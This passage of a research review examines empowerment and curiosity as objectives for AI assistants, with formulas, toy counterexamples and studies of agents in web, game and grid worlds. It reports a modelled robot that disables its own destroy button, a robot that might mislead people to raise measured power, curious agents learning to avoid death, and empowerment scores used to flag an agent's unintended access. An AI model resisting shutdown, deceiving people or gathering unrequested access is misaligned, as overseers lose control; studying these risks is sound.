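If the assistant enables the toggles, the person can flip any one of the seven or leave the board alone at each of the three steps. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. But every door stays shut, so every capability is zero. Goal revelation is also zero, because a person who keeps trying the doors produces the same course of events whichever room they want.

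If the robot enables the doors instead, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 possible sequences of events, or 3.70 bits. The person can now reach any goal with certainty, and the room they enter reveals the full 2 bits about what they wanted. A robot that maximises empowerment still chooses the toggles, and adding more toggles or steps would widen the gap in empowerment without limit.

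Part of this gap comes from counting every state along the way, but the original form of empowerment, which counts only the final state, produces the same ranking. After three steps the toggles can show 64 patterns, for a score of 6 bits, while the person can be in only five places, for a score of 2.32 bits.

In the second counterexample, the person pursues one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they end up with a failure that looks the same for both goals, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody then swaps the connections, pursuing the first goal produces the second and vice versa. The person now never attains their goal, but the course of events still reveals 0.9 bits about what they wanted, because an observer who knows about the swap can reverse the inference.

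The table gives all four quantities in bits, assuming that the person in the second counterexample has only two possible actions.

| Interface | Attainment floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles enabled, doors shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Doors enabled, toggles frozen | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Two goals, working connections | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
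| Two goals, swapped connections | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The second counterexample assumes that the person doesn't adapt. Someone who noticed the swap could get what they wanted by pursuing the opposite goal, just as someone using a reversed switch can press "off" to turn a light on. The problem is therefore most serious for complicated or changing interfaces, where people can't easily tell what has gone wrong.

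The first counterexample could be answered by using a selective sensor, like the one in *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, to leave the toggles out of the outcomes that count. But the designer would then have to know which differences people care about, and empowerment was attractive partly because it seemed not to require that knowledge. Measuring individual power requires the same knowledge, because the designer has to supply a list of goals. If the list contained a separate goal for each of the 64 toggle patterns, the toggles would score higher on individual power too. The three researchers warn that a robot could exploit the choice of this list.

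They also tested how closely the quantities agree in situations not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person could take eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was also a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

The order held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%, compared with 2% expected by chance. Near misses were common, and on average the state with the highest floor had higher goal revelation than 96% of the other states in its environment.

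These environments made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal for someone and nothing was scrambled. In realistic settings, most of what a person can influence has little to do with what they want, so an assistant that maximises empowerment could do much worse.

Of the observer's 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, 1.69 remained on average because actions were unreliable, so different behaviours could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.14 bits remained because two goals sometimes called for the same action. A person with only two ways of behaving can reveal at most 1 bit about their goal, even if they have a hundred possible goals.

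*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* also offers a floor that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. Let p be how often people attain the goal they pursue, and q the share of all candidate goals that a typical course of events satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. Then

I(G;ξ|s) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

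With p at 90% and q at 50%, the floor is 0.53 bits. If q is 25%, the floor rises to 1.37 bits, because luck is then a less likely explanation for success. This version still works if some goals overlap. But the formula also gives a positive value when people attain their goals less often than by chance, so one has to check that p is larger than q. The three researchers recommend the formula for monitoring but advise against training a system to increase its value, because the training would corrupt the measurement.

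### What happens to bystanders

Even a perfect measure of one person's power leaves out everyone else's. In one test in *Multi-Agent Empowerment*, 99 members of a simulated flock maximised the empowerment of a single leader, defined as its control over its own direction. They lined up with each other and gave up their freedom to choose their own direction, while the leader moved against the flock.

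*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for assistants. It gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to organise their work. This can happen without the assistant aiming to obstruct anyone, because its objective doesn't include the other people.

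They measured the harm by comparing two assistants in the same environment:

bystander's loss = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with discounting. The reference assistant might, for instance, act at random. If the loss is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The empowerment in this formula is the mutual information under people's actual behaviour rather than the channel's capacity, so it can also change when people merely act more or less predictably.

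Unlike measures of which states remain reachable, this measure captures a loss of influence even if nothing becomes impossible. For example, if a door now opens only when the assistant chooses to open it, the bystander may still get through, but their actions no longer affect whether it opens.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment, then calculated how a bystander's empowerment changed. The experiments took place in grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a target cell, with boxes in the way, and got a new target whenever they reached one. Some assistants had a body and had to push or pull the boxes, while others could move any box directly.

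The bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. *Goal Revelation* gives a narrower range, 27–56%, for the same study. Even with the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective. Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always make things worse for the bystander, so a more capable assistant with a suitable objective could help the user and do less damage.

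These percentages measure how often a bystander lost something, but not how much. They are weak evidence about how often real assistants would cause such losses, because the worlds were small and full of obstacles and the bystander never learned to work around the assistant. But they do show that an assistant can cause them without ill will or an unusual objective.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander loses overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. This is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it identifies bottlenecks as a likely source of trouble. If two people need a passage that the assistant controls, clearing the way for one can easily block the other.

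### An objective for a whole population

Adding up everybody's empowerment would at least count bystanders, but it would let a large gain for one person make up for another's total loss of power. The objectives of Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. The 2025 paper already combined the power of several people, and the 2026 paper derives the following formula from axioms about fairness:

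P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ(s))

The sum runs over all people h, and Iₕ is the individual power of person h. In this formula, ξ is a number above zero that sets the aversion to inequality and is unrelated to the course of events.

Suppose a user and a bystander have 2 bits each and ξ is 1, so P is 1 bit. An assistant could move a box so that the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 1. The total would stay the same, but P would fall to 0.68 bits, so the assistant has a reason not to move the box.

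The formula also protects a person's last bit, meaning their last free choice between two goals, but the protection depends on how many others stand to gain. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to zero. But raising two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each would outweigh that loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that the last bit is safe from any gains to k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, which would make the objective depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

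They combine P over time and over uncertain futures in a similar way, so that the robot prefers steady and predictable human power to power that comes and goes. The robot then maximises the result softly, which means it usually chooses actions with high scores but sometimes chooses others. They use soft maximisation because the measure almost certainly misses important aspects of power, which full maximisation could sacrifice for a slightly higher score.

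A robot that aims only to empower people would still have instrumental reasons to protect itself, as Omohundro predicted for goal-driven systems in general. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of their model, it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless people would press either button too often or depend too heavily on its help.

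The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research and shares the results, people may be unable to understand some of them. It might mislead people about each other's behaviour, if false expectations helped them to coordinate and achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, because they would occur only where they increased human power as the formula measures it. This defence is weak, because Heitzig and Potham themselves argue for soft maximisation on the grounds that the formula leaves things out.

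Their claims about safety are tentative. Heitzig and Potham gave the "cautious assessment" that softly maximising human power might be beneficial, and safer than maximising a utility function directly. In 2026 they still described it only as a possibly safer alternative to maximising external rewards, and called for independent researchers to look for ways it could fail. One danger they mention is that the robot's model of the world, or of human behaviour, could be wrong in a way that overstates people's power. The work with Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak does not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

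## Empowerment and curiosity measured in people and AI systems

Most of the results so far are proofs, or calculations for worlds small enough to list every state. Researchers have also estimated empowerment from records of language models doing tasks and people playing games, and have trained agents to seek control or novelty in much larger worlds. They can't calculate the exact quantities in these settings, so each study uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute often affects what the result means.

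### Language models on the web

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner wanted to assess language-model agents without writing a separate test for every skill. The method in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* needs only records of what an agent saw and did. For each situation s, it estimates

I(A;F|s) = average of log₂ [P(f|s,a) / P(f|s)]

where a is the agent's action and f is a later state, chosen at random with nearer states more likely. The ratio is large if knowing the action makes it much easier to predict what follows.

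A language model first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. Neural networks then learn to pick out the state that actually followed from among states taken from other records, first given only the situation and then given both the situation and the action. The difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the state's probability given both and its probability given the situation alone. The researchers call the average of this logarithm "effective empowerment". It depends on the agent's own behaviour, so it is a mutual information rather than a channel capacity.

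The researchers checked the method in two text-based games where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had the least effective empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. Counting worked badly once the researchers reworded the descriptions, because different descriptions of the same state were counted as different states. Its typical error was 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for the neural estimates.

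The estimates depended heavily on how competent the agent was. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Adding boxes or discs also widened the gap between the agents' effective empowerment and the channel capacity.

The largest test used WebArena, an environment of realistic websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. The table lists each model's success rate and estimated effective empowerment.

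| Website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11.1%, 0.42 bits | 14.4%, 0.51 bits | 12.2%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 4.7%, 0.42 bits | 14.2%, 0.71 bits | 17.1%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9.3%, 0.36 bits | 14.8%, 0.46 bits | 17.0%, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 15.5%, 0.50 bits | 12.8%, 0.69 bits | 15.0%, 0.55 bits |

Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on the first three sites, and no correlation on the shopping site. But each correlation compares only three models. The reward also discounts slow successes, and plain success rates correlate much less strongly with effective empowerment. On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest effective empowerment, and its successful runs took about 20 steps on average, compared with 14 for GPT-4o.

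### Control as a warning sign

*Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a project page from the research training programme MATS, describes a project that began as an attempt to measure power-seeking. It proposed estimating an agent's empowerment to detect when the agent gains power that nobody intended it to have. For example, the estimate should jump if an agent acquires administrator rights, even if nobody had listed this as a danger.

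Song and colleagues tested such a case by changing the shop administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. It never logged in without this memory, and GPT-4o-mini never logged in at all. Typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.365 bits, and typing invalid ones −0.127 bits. The exact value for an action can't be negative, so the second figure must include estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords, but for usernames it was too uncertain to count as evidence because there were only 22 invalid entries.

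The method therefore identified an important moment without anyone labelling it. This doesn't show that the agent was seeking power, because it couldn't do its assigned work without logging in. A high score may just mean that an agent is good at its job, so GPT-4o scoring almost twice as high as o3 on Reddit doesn't show that it was more power-seeking. A low score doesn't show that an agent has little power either, since it might have extensive access and use it the same way every time.

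The 2025 paper qualifies its claims more than the project page does. It states that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power, and that the measure misses influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. The measure seems most useful for showing a human reviewer where to look. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the task required the access that the agent gained.

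### What people look for in an alchemy game

The question for people is whether they explore to gain control or to reduce uncertainty. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who made a total of about 4.7 million attempts. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements to try to make new ones. The game has 720 elements and no score. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and they tend to make sense. For example, fire and earth make lava.

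The researchers defined the empowerment of an element as the number of other elements it can lead to. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and part of the game to predict what each combination would probably yield. The rival explanation was that people prefer elements they have rarely used. Its score for an element is

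U = √[log T / (t + 1)]

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has used the element. An unused element therefore scores about 3.3 times as high as one used ten times.

Brändle and colleagues compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative from the same inventory. The table shows how strongly each score predicted the choice. The second row comes from a simplified game with 97 players. The third comes from a version of that game, with 98 players, in which the elements had scrambled pictures and meaningless names.

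| Game | Empowerment | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Little Alchemy 2* | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Simplified game | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Simplified game without meanings | −0.05 | 0.09 |

Empowerment predicted choices better than uncertainty did, but only when people could use what they knew about the world to guess what an element might lead to. Empowerment also helped explain when people stopped. They were more likely to continue when their latest discoveries made many others possible.

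Some of this effect reflects a simpler wish for combinations that work. When the researchers compared only combinations with the same outcome, success or failure, the coefficient for empowerment was only 0.08, though still distinguishable from zero. The strongest predictor was how recently a player had used an element, with a coefficient of 1.76, partly because unsuccessful elements stay on the screen. The analysis also couldn't fully separate a preference for rarely used elements from random choice.

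More seriously, the study doesn't separate the desire for control from the desire for information. An element that leads to 83 others gives the player more to discover as well as more to make, so "human" raises both learnability and empowerment. A player who planned ahead and only wanted to see new elements would also prefer "human" to "alien". The results are therefore evidence against one short-sighted form of curiosity, but they don't show that people value control more than knowledge. A better test would have players choose between a tool they already understand and a new result they can't use.

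*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested four language models on the same game. In 500 attempts, the two versions of LLaMA 3.1 found 9 and 25 elements, GPT-4o found 35 and o1 found 177. People found 42 on average within the same limit. Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of the three weaker models, which depended mainly on uncertainty, but it influenced o1's choices more than people's. This might reflect better planning, but the game's recipes may also have been in o1's training data.

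Pan and colleagues also examined the layers of the larger LLaMA model. They found signals related to its choice and to uncertainty in the first two layers, but the clearest signal for empowerment appeared only in layer 72. They concluded that the model selects an element before it has computed what that element might lead to. The evidence for this is indirect, because the model gives its answer only after the last layer. But when they switched off the feature most closely related to empowerment, the model relied on empowerment even less.

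### Curiosity and staying alive

If learning requires survival, an agent trained only to be curious should learn to stay alive. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained such agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' reward was the error in their own predictions of what would happen next, so familiar scenes gave them little reward. They had no access to the game score.

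In reinforcement learning, an agent usually receives a signal when a game ends, and all later reward is treated as zero. If reward is never negative, this alone would teach the agent to prolong the game. The researchers therefore removed the signal, so that dying only returned the agent to the start. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. In Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, a long run leaves complicated patterns of bricks, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall.

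This supports the claim that a learner has reason to survive so that it can keep learning, even when dying only returns it to familiar ground. A permanent shutdown would be a far greater loss, but an agent would have to foresee this because it couldn't discover it by trial and error.

The design of the games limits what else one can conclude. Game designers usually reward players who stay alive with new scenes and levels, so novelty and survival go together. The better of the two main versions of the curious agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, but in some games curious agents did worse than random. The researchers also say only that they noticed the agents avoiding death, and they give no count of deaths. If dying led somewhere new and surprising, the same reward would give an agent a reason to die. Mantiuk and colleagues' information seeker, which kept sliding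 into the lava, shows that curiosity doesn't always protect an agent.

Prediction error measures surprise rather than information gain. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the difference by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent switch it to a random channel. With the television there, agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, though some eventually reached it.

An agent can also explore to gain control. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) compared this motive with novelty-seeking in small grid worlds where the agent earned a task reward only at the end. One agent received a bonus for novel scenes, and another for situations in which its action helped to predict what it saw next. The table gives the average number of frames, over ten runs, before each agent solved the task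 reliably.

| Task | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Control bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| Fetch a key to reach a ball | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The novelty bonus was clearly better in the first task and the control bonus in the third, while the differences in the second could have been due to chance. The second and third tasks both had a key, but the control bonus made almost no difference in the second, so the key alone probably doesn't explain its advantage in the third. Because the agents were also pursuing the task reward, the experiment shows how useful the bonuses were for exploration, but little about how agents would behave with either motive alone.

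### Gathering resources in Crafter

Two experiments from late 2026 used Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. Players gather food, water and materials, make tools and fend off monsters. Players who die lose everything they have collected and start again in a new random world.

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play an open-world game for up to 20 minutes without a set goal. They also trained agents for a million steps each, some with a novelty reward inspired by information gain and others with a reward for visiting varied states. They measured progress mainly by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, which the game did not reward.

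The novelty-seeking agents reached about as many achievements as the children, and their measured empowerment was higher. Making tools doesn't help a player survive in Crafter, so the agents were doing more than staying alive. This is evidence that a reward for novelty can lead an agent to acquire resources and abilities. But a new combination of items also counts as novel, so the agents may have collected items for their novelty rather than for what they could do with them later. Adults still explored further than any agent trained on an intrinsic reward.

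Adults who made more progress also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, progress was linked to higher entropy and empowerment but not to information gain, perhaps because many of the things they tried had no effect. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that these quantities may help motivate human exploration.

The empowerment calculation makes this hard to establish. It estimates the one-step channel capacity of each state from the player's own experience, treating untried actions as unpredictable, and adds up the capacities of all the states. A player who makes a new tool enters new states and so tends to get a higher total. Some correlation between empowerment and progress is therefore built into the measure, whatever the player wanted.

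No agent in that study sought empowerment, because calculating it took too much computation. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, addressed this by training two policies together. One learns skills that lead to distinguishable outcomes, which gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the state where the skills start. The other learns to reach states where this bound is high.

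After a billion steps in Crafter, their agent reached 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without a task reward. The agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. It also dodged or killed monsters, and early in training it built a shelter from plants and tables. An agent rewarded only for each step it survived learned to protect itself but not to make complex tools.

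These results extend the block-world experiments of Salge and colleagues to a much larger game, where the agent had to learn the rules. They also depend on Ji and colleagues' decision to count only the agent's inventory as an outcome, which they made because an agent with control over its health might value the ability to harm itself. This choice almost guarantees that the agent will collect things. It may also help explain the shelter, since placing a plant or a table changes the inventory whether or not it keeps monsters out. The survival skills are less likely to be a side effect of the choice. However, the evidence for both the shelter and the survival skills consists of examples from individual runs, with no count of how often they occurred.

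A simulated four-legged robot also behaved differently depending on which outcomes counted. When every part of its body and a nearby ball counted, it walked to the centre of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When only the ball's position counted, it went to the ball and stayed close. In both cases, the second policy then used the position that the first had reached, for instance by kicking the ball away. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. However, the experimenters decided when to switch, and nothing in the first policy's objective gave it a reason to stop gathering.

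### Predictions still to test

These experiments support two of the formal claims. Agents that maximise empowerment gather resources and protect themselves in a fairly complex world, and agents that seek novelty often do so too. But none of the experiments tested whether an information seeker with narrow questions becomes indifferent to shutdown once it has answered them. Testing this would require a world that the agent can learn completely and an off switch that it can reach before and after it has learned it.

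The panel with unknown wiring would also be easy to simulate, to check whether impatient information seekers break it open while empowerment maximisers leave it intact. None of these studies gave an agent a choice between learning something quickly and preserving an instrument it could keep using. Scarcity could matter too, and Belikov proposes an environment where limited energy prevents an agent from settling into one routine forever, but has yet to run the experiment.

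Testing the power-seeking theorems would require a different kind of study, because the theorems concern the share of reward functions that favour keeping options open. Researchers would have to train many agents on randomly chosen rewards and count how many avoid shutdown. Even that study would not cover the goals that developers train into language models, which are far from random.
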